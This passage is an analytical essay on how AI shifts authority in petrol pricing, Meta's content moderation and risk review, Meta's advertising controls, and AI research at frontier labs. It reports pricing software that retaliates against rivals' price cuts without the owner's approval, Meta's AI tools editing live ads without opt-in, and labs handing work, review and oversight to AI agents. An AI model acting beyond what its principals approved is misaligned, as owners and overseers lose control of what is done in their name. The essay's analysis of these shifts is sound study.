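The petrol station owners can also lose authority over their own stations' conduct. Neither owner ever chose the market price, but each used to decide whether to undercut the other, and an owner who disliked going along with high prices could refuse. Once software makes that decision, the owner may not know that the software has a policy of retaliating against price cuts, let alone have approved it.

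The fund in the flash crash did not lose decision authority, because its staff wrote the selling rule themselves. If ten fund managers herd by following the same model, each can still overrule it, so none has given up a formal power. But they no longer disagree with one another, and that disagreement used to supply buyers when others wanted to sell. Nobody was ever in charge of it, so the market could get worse without any authority passing from one party to another, unless the managers have also become nominal supervisors who approve whatever the model recommends.

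Owners who want to regain control over pricing could start by simulating their local market and forcing a rival's price cut, as Calvano and colleagues did, to see how their own software responds. If it retaliates and then returns to a high price, the owner can decide whether the business should behave that way. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest testing the complete system, including the information it receives and how often it sets prices, because checking only the model and its instructions could miss what keeps its prices high.

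## Content moderation: who applies the rules and who writes them

Someone decides what people may post on Facebook, unlike the market price of petrol, which no one sets. Content moderation is the work of applying such rules by leaving a post up, removing it or making it harder to find. Platforms have long paid outside contractors to do much of this work. In 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was replacing many of them with language models. The contractors are clearly losing work, but how much authority they can lose depends on how much they had.

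### One post, from rule to appeal

Facebook (now Meta) had always removed the sentence "I hate all men" as an attack on a gender. In January 2019 it told moderators to allow for recent heartbreak, so "I just broke up with my boyfriend, and I hate all men" could stay up. The example comes from *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019), a report on a Phoenix office run by the contractor Cognizant. Suppose a woman posts the second sentence and an acquaintance reports it.

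The rule already exists in a public version and a longer internal version, with a 15,000-word companion document for difficult questions. Official changes arrive every other Wednesday, and extra guidance comes almost daily.

Software then sorts the reports. A classifier, a program that estimates whether a post breaks a rule, may act on the post before any person sees it. Otherwise the post goes into a reviewer's queue. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020), an overview of enforcement methods, explains that platforms group near-identical posts to save reviewers' time, so one decision can apply to many copies.

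The reviewer in Phoenix handles up to 400 posts a day and has less than 30 seconds to decide whether each one breaks a rule and, if so, which rule. Removing a bad post for the wrong reason counts as an error.

A Cognizant reviewer makes about 1,500 decisions a week, and a quality auditor checks 50 or 60 of them. The auditor also works for Cognizant and earns a dollar an hour more. Facebook's own staff check some of the auditor's verdicts. If the reviewer removes a post, its writer can appeal to Facebook. A few disputes reach the Oversight Board, which Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described as a sort of "Supreme Court", according to Lawfare.

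| Decision | Who made it at Facebook in 2019 | What a contracted reviewer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Executives | Almost nothing |
| Setting rules | The company's policy staff | Fill gaps, or ask for guidance if managers allowed it |
| Deciding single cases | Classifiers and contracted reviewers | Decide, subject to audit |
| Overriding | Auditors, company staff and later the Oversight Board | Dispute an auditor's verdict |

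Reviewers were far removed from the people who could override the rules. After the actor Burt Reynolds died, Facebook's nudity detection removed a famous photograph of him, and within a day the company told the press that it would restore it. BuzzFeed News' *Burt's Bush And XXXTentacion's Death* reports that outsourced moderators learned of the exception four days later, after spending hours deleting the photograph.

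### How much discretion reviewers had

Moderators once had more freedom. According to Lawfare's summary of the legal scholar Kate Klonick's account, the standard in the early days at Facebook and YouTube was roughly "Feel bad? Take it down". As the platforms grew, they replaced it with detailed rules, partly to reduce how many personal judgments moderators made. The rule writers therefore took authority from moderators long before language models could do the job. Moderation jobs kept growing afterwards. Facebook had 4,500 moderators in May 2017 and about 15,000 by the end of 2018.

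The accuracy score narrowed their freedom further. At the Phoenix site, "accuracy" meant that auditors agreed with the reviewer, and the target was 95%. In a sample of 55 decisions, a third disagreement brings the score down to 94.5%. If auditors would agree with 95% of everything a reviewer decides, the chance of at least three disagreements in a random sample is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{55}{k}(0.05)^k(0.95)^{55-k}\approx 0.52$$

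A reviewer whom auditors would agree with exactly 95% of the time would therefore miss the target by chance in about half of all weeks, and one at 97% would miss it in almost a quarter. Since a score below 95 put the reviewer's job at risk, the sensible strategy was to predict the auditor's decision. A moderator whom Newton calls Miguel pointed out that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, it would count as a correct decision. A former moderator told The New Republic about preparing for audits similarly, by working out which internal policy would justify each borderline ruling.

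The 16 moderators in India interviewed for *To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) had even less room for judgment because of time pressure. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), which describes the research, they routinely received about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds. They often did the quick cases first and left the complicated ones. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. The people who designed those steps therefore influenced what people could say online, probably without meaning to.

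Moderators still had some discretion. Chatterjee and colleagues found that they relied on patterns, shared knowledge and their own perceptions, and settled on plausible rulings rather than consistent ones. Eadon's interview study of one mid-size platform's in-house team stresses how much discernment the work requires, as moderators have to remember decision trees and changing policies. In interviews for *Interpretation Makes All the Difference*, however, TikTok moderators described high pressure and limited agency.

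Contractors sometimes made rules too. Cognizant's managers discouraged staff from sending questions to Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying the client. When the standards did not clearly cover erotic asphyxiation, a team leader announced that images of choking could stay unless the fingers pressed into the skin. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the team leader had real but not formal authority over the rule.

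Moderators could rarely use what they knew to change policy. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) used European data protection law to obtain the contracts of moderators in Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the contracts did not tell moderators what their work would involve. Earlier research they reviewed found that moderators can't influence platform policy, and that quality analysts have more influence than moderators even when the moderators know more about the subject.

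### Meta's move to language models

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. The vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said the shift would not change its Community Standards. Experts would design, train and evaluate the systems, and people would still make the most complex and high-impact decisions. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

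The change was already further along than "the next few years" suggested. In June the *Financial Times* reported that language models had replaced about half of all human review requests, and that Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the replacement of the first half to 2025. Both figures cover only work that would otherwise have gone to people, not the much larger volume that classifiers handled anyway.

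heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* gives the test results behind the plan: on average, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. If human reviewers got 8 decisions in 100 wrong, as they did in Phoenix in early 2019, the models would get about 7 wrong. That is a real improvement but a modest one, and it depends on whose rulings Meta treated as correct. The reported savings run to billions of dollars a year, although Meta denies that cost is the reason for the change.

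Some employees thought the rollout was too fast. They said the models still blocked or hid harmless posts and that Meta lacked adequate ways to measure the models' performance. Meta disputes this, and its published error rate doesn't resolve the disagreement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced in a quarter. For 200 billion items, that could mean nearly 200 million mistakes. Most of those items were never candidates for removal, so the rate doesn't show how often a removal was wrong.

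Job losses followed at the contractors. Meta ended a large contract in February 2026, leaving more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators without work, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). Annotators label examples and write sample answers from which AI models learn. In April, The Journal reported that Covalen, a Dublin firm working for Meta, had told staff that 720 jobs were at risk. Over 500 were in AI annotation, and others were in moderation and quality analysis. Covalen cited "business conditions", while the workers' union said that Meta was cancelling contracts to pay for AI. If the union is right, some of these people lost their jobs to help pay for AI, whether or not it could do their work.

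Later in the year, a former Covalen annotator said in the Irish Examiner's *AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online* that she and her colleagues had been training bots that would "eventually take your job". Meta told the newspaper that people would always help review the most severe cases involving reports to law enforcement, such as child safety and credible threats of violence.

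Meta had less success with its wider plans to replace staff. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company considered cutting some teams by up to 60%, then dropped a second round of layoffs because its AI agents had underdelivered. Those plans covered the whole company, so they are a poor guide to moderation, where the tasks are narrower and Meta has millions of past rulings to learn from.

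### Did authority move along with the work?

Meta arguably displaced labor much more than authority. Its contracted reviewers set no goals and few rules, and in individual cases they mostly tried to guess what an auditor would think. If a model now makes the same guess, the woman with the broken heart is still subject to a rule that Meta wrote. When Meta loosened its hate speech policies in early 2025, it probably changed what people could post far more than any reviewer ever did.

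Language models might even give the rule writers more control. In a talk recorded in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, the moderation specialist Dave Willner explains that a model can read a policy document and follow it, so staff can test different wordings in real time. The exception for the Reynolds photograph took four days to reach moderators, but a change to a model's instructions could take effect almost immediately. Policy staff could also take back the decisions that team leaders used to improvise.

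But no policy document covers every post. The woman might write that her boyfriend left her last spring and that men are trash. Somebody or something has to decide whether last spring is recent and whether "trash" expresses hatred. In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues argue that AI systems answer such questions by generating vast networks of tiny rules, which they call "rules by the millions", and that these escape ordinary oversight. Meta's staff would not have written most of these rules and may not know they exist.

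Many of the models' answers come from the reviewers they replace. According to heise online, Meta trained its models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so a reviewer's reading of one satirical post in 2025 can influence thousands of rulings after she has lost her job. Chatterjee and colleagues found that human moderators also carry old readings over to new cases. A coworker can talk a moderator out of a bad reading, but a model keeps applying it until someone at Meta notices the problem and changes the model or its instructions.

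This argument is easy to overstate, because rulings made every 19 seconds under a quota don't teach a model very well. Twenty specialists with an hour for each difficult case might correct it better than a thousand rushed reviewers. But they would need to find the model's mistakes and know enough languages and communities to recognize them.

Finding them can be hard even with careful audits. Suppose a model misreads a harmless slang word that appears in one post in 10,000. A random audit of 5,000 decisions has about a 61% chance of containing no example:

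$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{5{,}000}\approx 0.61$$

Across a billion decisions, the same error would produce 100,000 wrong rulings. Some human reviewers would misread the word too, but others would know it, so their rulings would vary and the disagreement might alert somebody. The Oversight Board has also worried about systematic errors that affect millions of decisions, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026).

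Appeals should catch such errors better than random audits, because the people who use the word are the ones who will complain. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* says that users deserve to know whether a person or a machine removed their post, and that they should be able to add context when they appeal. Meta's March announcement promised people a key role in appeals over disabled accounts but not in appeals over single posts. If models also decide most of those appeals, Meta will collect fewer new human rulings that it could use to correct the models.

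Meta also plans to use AI to help measure how much prohibited content remains on its platforms. This measurement depends heavily on how human reviewers interpret rules they had no say in. In late 2025, the estimated share of Instagram views that involved adult nudity or sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributes to changes in reviewers' training and workflows. If similar models both enforce a rule and measure how well it works, a mistake they share might not show up in the statistics.

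Contractors could also see what Meta was doing and tell others. MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation* describes Kenyan workers at a subcontractor who reported seeing intimate recordings from Meta's smart glasses. Meta later faced a lawsuit. The workers had no power to stop the recordings, but their reports gave people outside the company a reason to try to stop them.

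The contractors lost far more work than authority. Their limited authority to interpret unclear rules has shifted partly to the models and partly to the Meta staff who choose the training examples, write the instructions and decide which errors to fix. Whether those staff control the models' interpretations depends on how many independent human judgments they continue to collect.

### Reviewers who could delay a launch

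Another group of reviewers at Meta had much more authority to lose. These risk reviewers assessed whether new features for Instagram, WhatsApp or Facebook might violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. Product teams could not release an update to billions of users without their approval. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments.

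Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists risks and requirements. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements and launches. People still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. In most cases the product team decides whether to ask for a human review.

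Suppose a team wants to suggest new contacts to teenagers. Under the old process, a reviewer with doubts could delay the feature by withholding approval. Now it goes ahead unless the software holds it up or the team asks for help. The team also writes the answers that the software uses to decide, much as Polish job-center clerks could influence an unemployed person's profile by what they entered.

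Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed that it was considering automation for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. An audit might find a bad decision only after millions of teenagers had used the feature.

Most of the reviewers' authority therefore went to the product teams, who can now judge for themselves whether they have met the requirements. The staff who write the questionnaire and set the requirements also gained some, because their choices now apply to every project that no person examines. The software selects which risks to list in each case, but it did not gain the reviewers' freedom to raise objections that the form's designers had not anticipated.

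The product teams' incentives make this transfer more worrying. Meta evaluates them partly on how quickly they launch products, and Zvika Krieger, its former director of responsible innovation, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts. He also said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, defended the use of AI in these reviews, saying that automated flagging could reduce duplicated work if people kept checks on it.

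Even if Meta had found new jobs for all its risk reviewers, they would have lost the power to hold up a launch. Stricter laws on online platforms may have preserved some of that power in Europe. According to an internal announcement, decisions about products and user data in the European Union, and oversight of them, would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

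## Advertising: how advertisers' choices became suggestions

Since 2021, Meta has turned many of its advertisers' instructions into suggestions, which its software can set aside when it predicts better results elsewhere. Meta could reassign the decisions of its moderators and risk reviewers as it liked, because they worked for the company or its contractors. Advertisers are customers and might expect more say over what they buy. They supplied $59.4 billion of Meta's $60.8 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026).

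### How an ad reaches a screen

When a woman opens Instagram, Meta has a fraction of a second to choose one ad to show between two posts, perhaps one from an online tent shop. A retrieval system first cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to thousands. PPC Land, a trade news site, identifies this system as Andromeda, which Meta unveiled in December 2024. Other models then predict how likely the woman is to respond to each remaining ad, for instance by buying a tent. Finally, the ads compete in an auction, in which Meta weighs each bid together with the predicted response and the ad's quality.

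The shop's owner doesn't choose the bids in these auctions. She could set a cap, but Meta recommends a strategy without one, in which its software bids for her and tries to get the most out of her budget. A textbook version of the software's problem starts with a series of chances to show the ad. Chance $i$ has a predicted value $v_i$ and a price $p_i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the shop buys it and 0 if not. With a budget of $B$, the software should

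$$\text{maximize} \sum_i v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i x_i \le B$$

The best use of the money is to buy the chances that offer the most value per dollar and stop when the budget runs out. That means buying every chance for which $v_i/p_i$ is at least some cutoff $\lambda$, or equivalently every chance that costs no more than $v_i/\lambda$. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The shop's own bid therefore affects whether it wins but not what it pays, and it will win the chances it wants by always bidding

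$$b_i = \frac{v_i}{\lambda}$$

The prices aren't known in advance, so the software adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes. If the budget is running out too early in the day, it raises $\lambda$, which lowers every bid.

Suppose a tent sale is worth $60 to the shop, the budget is 70 cents and $\lambda$ is 2:

| Person | Predicted chance of a sale | Predicted value | Highest rival bid | Shop's bid | Result |
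|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | $1.20 | $0.50 | $0.60 | Wins, pays $0.50 |
| Ben | 1% | $0.60 | $0.20 | $0.30 | Wins, pays $0.20 |
| Cleo | 0.5% | $0.30 | $0.25 | $0.15 | Loses |

The owner supplies the objective (sales), the budget and the value of a sale. Meta estimates each person's chance of buying, sets $\lambda$ and runs the auction. If Meta's model had put Ana's chance at 1%, the shop would have bid 30 cents and lost the auction for her, and the owner would never have known. Meta's real auction is more complicated, but the owner and Meta divide the work in much the same way.

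An exclusion adds a constraint to this problem. If the owner refuses to advertise in a certain place, $x_i$ must be 0 for every chance there, however high its predicted value. Meta has been loosening or removing these constraints.

### The controls that Meta loosened

Advantage+ is Meta's name for the automated settings and campaigns that take over decisions about audience, placement, budget and the ads themselves. PPC Land traces it partly to Apple, which in April 2021 began restricting the tracking that let Meta connect an ad to a later purchase. Meta then had to estimate much of what it used to observe, and a single advertiser has too little data to make those estimates alone.

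| Control | What Meta changed | What advertisers could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing interests to target | Software could look beyond them, at first by choice and from late 2021 automatically for some goals | Set firm limits on location and minimum age |
| Excluding people by interest | Removed in January 2025 | Exclude their own lists, such as existing customers |
| Excluding placements | From October 2025, a default allowed some spending on them | Switch the default off |
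| Excluding placements, again | From August 2026, Meta began removing the option from four types of campaign | Lower their bids, or block a few placements for a whole account |

Jon Loomer's *Meta Advertiser Field Notes* describes the first of these changes, wider targeting, which Meta introduced as a checkbox in 2021. By the end of that year, advertisers who wanted sales or similar results could no longer turn it off. Meta later changed age and gender settings in the same way, so an advertiser can now enter "women aged 25 to 40" as a suggestion.

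In May 2025 Meta replaced its separate automated campaigns with a status that any sales, app or leads campaign can have. Meta's guide for developers, *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads*, lists three conditions. The budget must be set for the whole campaign, so that software can move money between ad sets (groups of ads that share settings). At least one ad set must not restrict the audience too tightly, which it can avoid, for example, by treating the advertiser's choice of age as a suggestion. No ad set may restrict where its ads appear, for example by excluding Instagram Stories. If a campaign fails any condition, its status changes to "disabled".

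Under these rules, a tent shop that excluded a single placement lost the status for its entire campaign but could still run the campaign. PPC Land overstates what Meta's guide describes when it says that the structure prohibits exclusions within a campaign. According to the guide, advertisers can also exclude placements for their whole account without losing the status, so Meta's automation can evidently operate with firm exclusions. Meta's *Version 23.0* (2025), the release notes for the change, calls the status a sign of "an optimal level of automation", which implies that any restriction is a departure from the best setup.

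### When no means up to 5%

In October 2025 Meta introduced an option to spend up to 5% of an advertiser's money on each placement that the advertiser had excluded. It applied to sales and leads campaigns, when Meta's software judged that the spending was likely to improve results. Suppose the tent shop has a budget of $10,000 and has excluded three placements. The most that could go to places it had refused is

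$$3 \times 0.05 \times \$10{,}000 = \$1{,}500$$

With ten exclusions, the maximum would be half the budget. The actual amount could be much lower, because the software would spend only where it predicted a benefit.

Every advertiser could stop Meta from spending a limited amount on placements they had excluded, but the default depended on how they bought their ads. Crochat (2025) announced the option on Meta's behalf in *Introducing Limited Spend on Excluded Placements in Marketing API*, which is addressed to advertisers who connect their own software to Meta's systems. For them, nothing changed unless they asked for it, and they could still exclude a placement completely. In Ads Manager, Meta's ordinary web interface, the box was already ticked, according to PPC Land's *Meta pushes spending 5% on excluded placements for sales and leads campaigns*, which cites a marketer, Bram Van der Hallen,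 who documented the screen. An agency with custom software therefore kept its exclusions without doing anything, while a shop owner using Ads Manager had to notice the new checkbox and untick it.

### When no means a lower bid

On August 20, 2026, *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Meta was warning some advertisers that they would lose placement exclusions altogether. The extent of the change was unclear at first, and Meta's help pages still described manual selection as available. By October 12, Meta had removed the controls from campaigns for sales, leads, app promotion and engagement, but kept them for awareness and website traffic campaigns, according to *Meta offers updated ad placement control guidance* (Hutchinson, 2026). The marketing blog post *Meta Removes Placement Exclusions* (R., 2026) reported that the removal was still reaching accounts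 gradually in November and that it also covers exclusions of devices and operating systems.

Instead, Meta points advertisers to value rules, which raise or lower their bids for particular people or places. A rule can lower a bid by at most 90%. If the software would have bid $10 for a slot, the largest cut reduces the bid to $1. If the highest rival bid is 80 cents, the shop still wins and pays 80 cents. In the formula, the bid becomes $0.1\,v_i/\lambda$, which is never zero. Value rules also offer only seven placement choices, while PPC Land's *Some Meta advertisers lose placement controls* (2026) counts 21 placements on Meta's help page.

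Jon Loomer, who advises advertisers on Meta's tools, thinks the alarm is exaggerated. In the podcast episode *What Does the Removal of Placement Control Mean?*, Loomer (2026) argues that a 90% cut will probably eliminate a placement in practice. He also thinks advertisers exclude placements far too often and harm their own results, as did the hiring managers who overruled their test. Some placements do produce cheap, worthless clicks, especially Audience Network, which shows ads in other companies' apps and websites. But he knows of none that produces worthless purchases, so software that optimizes for purchases is unlikely to waste money there.

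This is a good argument about waste, but it is weaker for advertisers who want to avoid a placement for other reasons. A bank may have promised its regulator that its ads won't appear in certain apps, or a toy company may not want to appear beside violent videos. A low cost per purchase doesn't help these advertisers if their ads appear there at all. They can still block Audience Network for their whole account and use content filters and lists of blocked publishers, although Meta says it can't guarantee that all the remaining content will meet their standards. An agency that runs several clients through one account can't apply an account-wide block to only one of them.

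Loomer also expected advertisers to keep the controls where waste is a real danger, including in engagement campaigns, but Meta removed them from those campaigns. R. points out that the rule depends on the campaign's official objective, so an advertiser who runs a sales campaign but asks the software to pursue link clicks also loses the controls. Loomer says the clicks Audience Network supplies are cheap but poor in quality.

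Advertisers with their own software have since become less protected from Meta's defaults. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's API v27 may add catalog products to new ads by default*, reports that from November 4 the newest version of the API that such software uses may add products from an advertiser's catalog to a new ad if Meta is highly confident that they match it. New sales ad sets aimed at particular mobile devices will also reach people on other devices. Advertisers can opt out of both, but the setting for refusing the extra products is nested four levels deep in the code that describes an ad.

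### Does the automation sell more?

Meta defends its approach by saying that its software gets better results than its customers' instructions do. MediaPost's *Meta Further Consolidates Ad-Targeting Options* reports Meta's finding that the median cost per conversion (a purchase or other desired action) improved by 22.6% without interest exclusions. In another Meta experiment, automated placements had a cost per action 11.7% lower than manual ones. Meta did not publish that experiment's sample size or explain how the manual group had set up its placements. Advertisers who had carefully removed one bad placement would count as manual, as would those who had removed nearly every placement.

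Some of the evidence comes from larger tests. When Meta decided to let people browse products from ads already running, it cited a trial with 117,700 advertisers that produced 3% more conversions, according to *Meta will turn on product browsing in existing ads on October 28* (Rijo, 2026). Strike Social, an outside firm, analyzed more than 1,000 online retail campaigns and also found gains, with a 44% lower cost per result in automated campaigns, according to PPC Land's overview of the dispute. But advertisers presumably chose which campaigns to automate, and may have picked the ones that suited automation.

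All of these comparisons depend on counting results correctly, which is hard. Suppose 1,000 people see the tent ad and 50 of them buy a tent. In a similar group of 1,000 people who never see it, 40 buy one. Meta may credit the ad with all 50 sales in its reports, although the ad caused only about 10. If the ads cost $500 and each tent sells for $60, the shop appears to get $6 in sales for every dollar of advertising, when the ads brought in only $1.20.

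The bidding software can make this problem worse. If $v_i$ reflects how likely a person is to buy after seeing the ad, the software will bid high for people who had already decided to buy. To find the people the ad would persuade, it would have to predict how much the ad would raise each person's chance of buying.

PPC Land cites one test in which Advantage+ caused only 17% of the conversions that Meta's reports credited to it. PPC Land doesn't say who ran the test, so the figure is weak evidence of how large the gap usually is. In August 2025, a former Meta product manager, Samujjal Purkayastha, alleged in a formal complaint that Meta had overstated the returns on one type of ad by 17% to 19% because it counted shipping fees and taxes as revenue. Meta has not publicly resolved the allegation.

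Advertisers can check for themselves whether ads work by withholding them from a random group of people and comparing sales, and Meta offers studies of this kind. A large retailer can afford to run these tests regularly. A tent shop with a few dozen sales a month probably couldn't tell a real effect from luck, so it has to rely on reports from the company that sells the slots, runs the auction and bids on the shop's behalf. One agency executive complained to The Verge that the platforms are "basically checking their own homework".

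The growth of the business doesn't settle the question either. In July 2026, Meta said that its end-to-end Advantage+ tools had passed an annual revenue run-rate (current revenue projected over a full year) of $75 billion, up from $60 billion three quarters earlier (Meta, 2025). On the same basis, all of Meta's advertising came to about $238 billion, so these tools accounted for nearly a third. Many advertisers must be satisfied, or they would spend less. But Meta also made automation the default and removed alternatives during this period, so the growth reflects both what advertisers preferred and what Meta set up for them.

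### Google gave some controls back

Google launched Performance Max, its closest equivalent to Advantage+, in 2021. An advertiser provides a goal, a budget, text and images, and Google's software distributes the ads across Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other places. The main difference is that many of Google's users are already searching for something, while Meta's software has to predict what might interest someone looking at a friend's photos.

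Performance Max at first gave advertisers few ways to keep their ads off particular searches. In January 2025 Google began letting all advertisers add negative keywords, which block an ad from appearing in searches for those words. In March it raised the limit from 100 to 10,000 per campaign. A tent shop can now block its ads from searches for "circus tent", even if Google's software rates those searches as promising. Google also added reports on how each channel performs, so advertisers can see more of how the software spent their money.

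R. notes that Google now makes AI Max, a set of automated features, the default in its ordinary search campaigns. But Performance Max shows that a company can automate bidding and placement and still accept firm refusals from advertisers. Other sellers of advertising have done the same. In August 2025, Microsoft introduced lists of up to 10,000 blocked websites, and that December, Amazon added new categories of content that advertisers can exclude. Meta's decision to replace exclusions with discounts was therefore a business choice, which the company could reverse.

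### Can advertisers control the outcome with a goal and a budget?

The obvious reply to complaints about lost control is that advertisers still make the decisions that matter. They choose what they want and how much to pay for it, and they can stop if they dislike the results. On this view, ad placement is a technical detail that a shop owner doesn't need to control.

The owner still chooses the campaign's goal, and that choice has large effects. Loomer finds that a campaign optimized for link clicks will spend much of its budget on Audience Network, while one optimized for purchases will spend little or nothing there.

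The software may still neglect an advertiser's other goals. PPC Land describes ads for brands aimed at women aged 22 to 35 that went to men and to people over 64. It blames the system for putting clicks ahead of the intended audience, and says older users click more often.

She also has to choose her goal from Meta's list, which covers only things Meta can count. "Sell tents, but never beside gambling ads" is a sensible goal. But once Meta turns that exclusion into a discount, its software can place her ads beside gambling ads if that sells more tents. In effect, Meta decides how many extra sales justify such a placement, which an owner would normally consider part of her own goal.

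Budgets give advertisers firmer control, but they have failed too, and advertisers can then stop the overspending only if they are monitoring their campaigns. On April 23, 2024, Meta's systems spent daily budgets within hours across thousands of accounts. One online retailer lost $13,000 in three hours and got nothing for it. Some advertisers got back only 50% to 67% of their money, as credit for more ads.

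She can also leave, but her alternatives are limited. EMARKETER's *Meta shifts campaign control from marketers to AI* notes that all six major US social media companies now offer automated campaigns. A platform can offer automation without forbidding exclusions, so some may suit her better. But if most of her customers use Instagram, leaving could cost her more than a few unwanted placements would. Like the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, she accepts the software's choices as long as they are better for her than having no ads there.

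So far there is no sign that advertisers are leaving in large numbers. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that Meta's advertising revenue rose to $63.06 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that the average price of an ad rose 14%. But the quarter ended on September 30, only weeks after the placement controls began to disappear, and advertisers usually need longer than that to move their budgets.

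*Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) reports that new terms from October 30 hold advertisers solely responsible for changes that Meta's AI tools make to their ads. Agencies say that these tools have added links, translations and AI-generated images to ads without anyone opting in, and one agency, Exverus, took live ads down. In June 2026, automated changes to an ad for the outdoor retailer REI produced an image of a bicycle that could not physically exist. Under the new terms, an advertiser in that position would be responsible for an image it neither made nor approved.

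Most of this authority has gone to Meta, which sets the defaults and decides which controls exist. How well its engineers control the ranking models is a separate question. Advertisers may soon delegate some of their remaining authority. In April 2026 Meta opened its advertising system to outside AI agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, which can create campaigns on an advertiser's behalf. If the tent shop's owner tells an agent to "get more customers", the agent may choose the objective and propose the budget, and the owner might only approve the two decisions in the reply above instead of making them.

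### Jobs in advertising

Much of a media buyer's job used to be researching audiences, testing placements and dividing up budgets. Advantage+ now does a large share of this work, which leaves buyers to supply many versions of each ad and check whether the reported results are real. In May 2025, Mark Zuckerberg described a future in which a business connects its bank account and doesn't need to provide images, a target audience or measurement. In response, Friedrich Dromm predicted that classic advertising agencies could be gone as early as 2028.

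Large agency groups are shrinking for several reasons. WPP went from about 114,000 employees at the end of 2023 to about 108,000 a year later, while it was losing clients. In December 2025, Omnicom announced around 4,000 job cuts after buying a rival, Interpublic, and such mergers usually eliminate duplicate jobs with or without AI. Neither figure shows how many of the lost jobs were in buying ads on platforms like Meta's, rather than in accounting, design or strategy.

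Marketing jobs outside the agencies may be doing better. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts that the number of advertising and marketing managers will grow faster than average in the decade to 2034, though the category includes many people who never adjust a campaign's settings. Automation may also create advertising that would not otherwise exist. More than 9 million small businesses use at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads. Many of them probably could never have afforded an agency, so their use of the tools took no work from agencies.

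The placement controls disappeared without any layoffs. A media buyer who set up campaigns in July 2026 could have the same job and clients in September but no longer be able to keep those clients' ads out of a placement.

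## AI research: machines do the work, people set the direction

Media buyers kept their jobs but lost control over placements. At frontier AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which build the most capable models, people have instead given up most of the work but still make the biggest decisions. In less than two years, these companies turned over most of their programming to their own models, which now help to build their successors.

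*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides the transfer of AI research and development to AI agents into three components. Execution includes writing code and preparing training data. Review means monitoring agents for harmful behavior and checking the quality of their work. Decision-making covers setting research direction and authorizing steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run or the release of a model.

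Handoff would be complete if agents developed their successors with no human direction, execution, review or authorization. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI testing organization Apollo Research, write that companies expect this in 2027 or 2028. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), one of the documents they cite, describes the more limited goal of having an automated researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028.

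### How much of the work AI does

Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, its model Claude wrote only a few percent of the company's new code. By May 2026 the share was over 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and by November it was over 90%. The May figure is a share of the lines of code that staff merged into the company's production codebase, so it doesn't measure Claude's share of projects, working hours or decisions.

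In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, which Anthropic thinks is also somewhat high.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a different measure, a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of a task under close human direction. At level 4, "AI leads", they complete most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the output. In August 2026, AI led 26% of Anthropic's measured R&D work, up from under 1% in February. More than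 90% was at level 3 or above, and no category of work was fully autonomous.

Under the definition of "leads", a person still makes the request and approves the result, but the word is easy to misread. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes a stage at which AI makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. The summary of the Handoff report likewise interprets the 26% as meaning that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents. The body of the report, however, describes decision-making as the least advanced component and states that people still control these major decisions.

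An agent asked to find out why a network slows down may make hundreds of small choices while fixing it, but it didn't decide that the network was worth fixing. The average could still hide exceptions. If AI leads every task in one line of research, people might have little influence there even though they closely direct most of the company's work.

### Fifty transcripts a week

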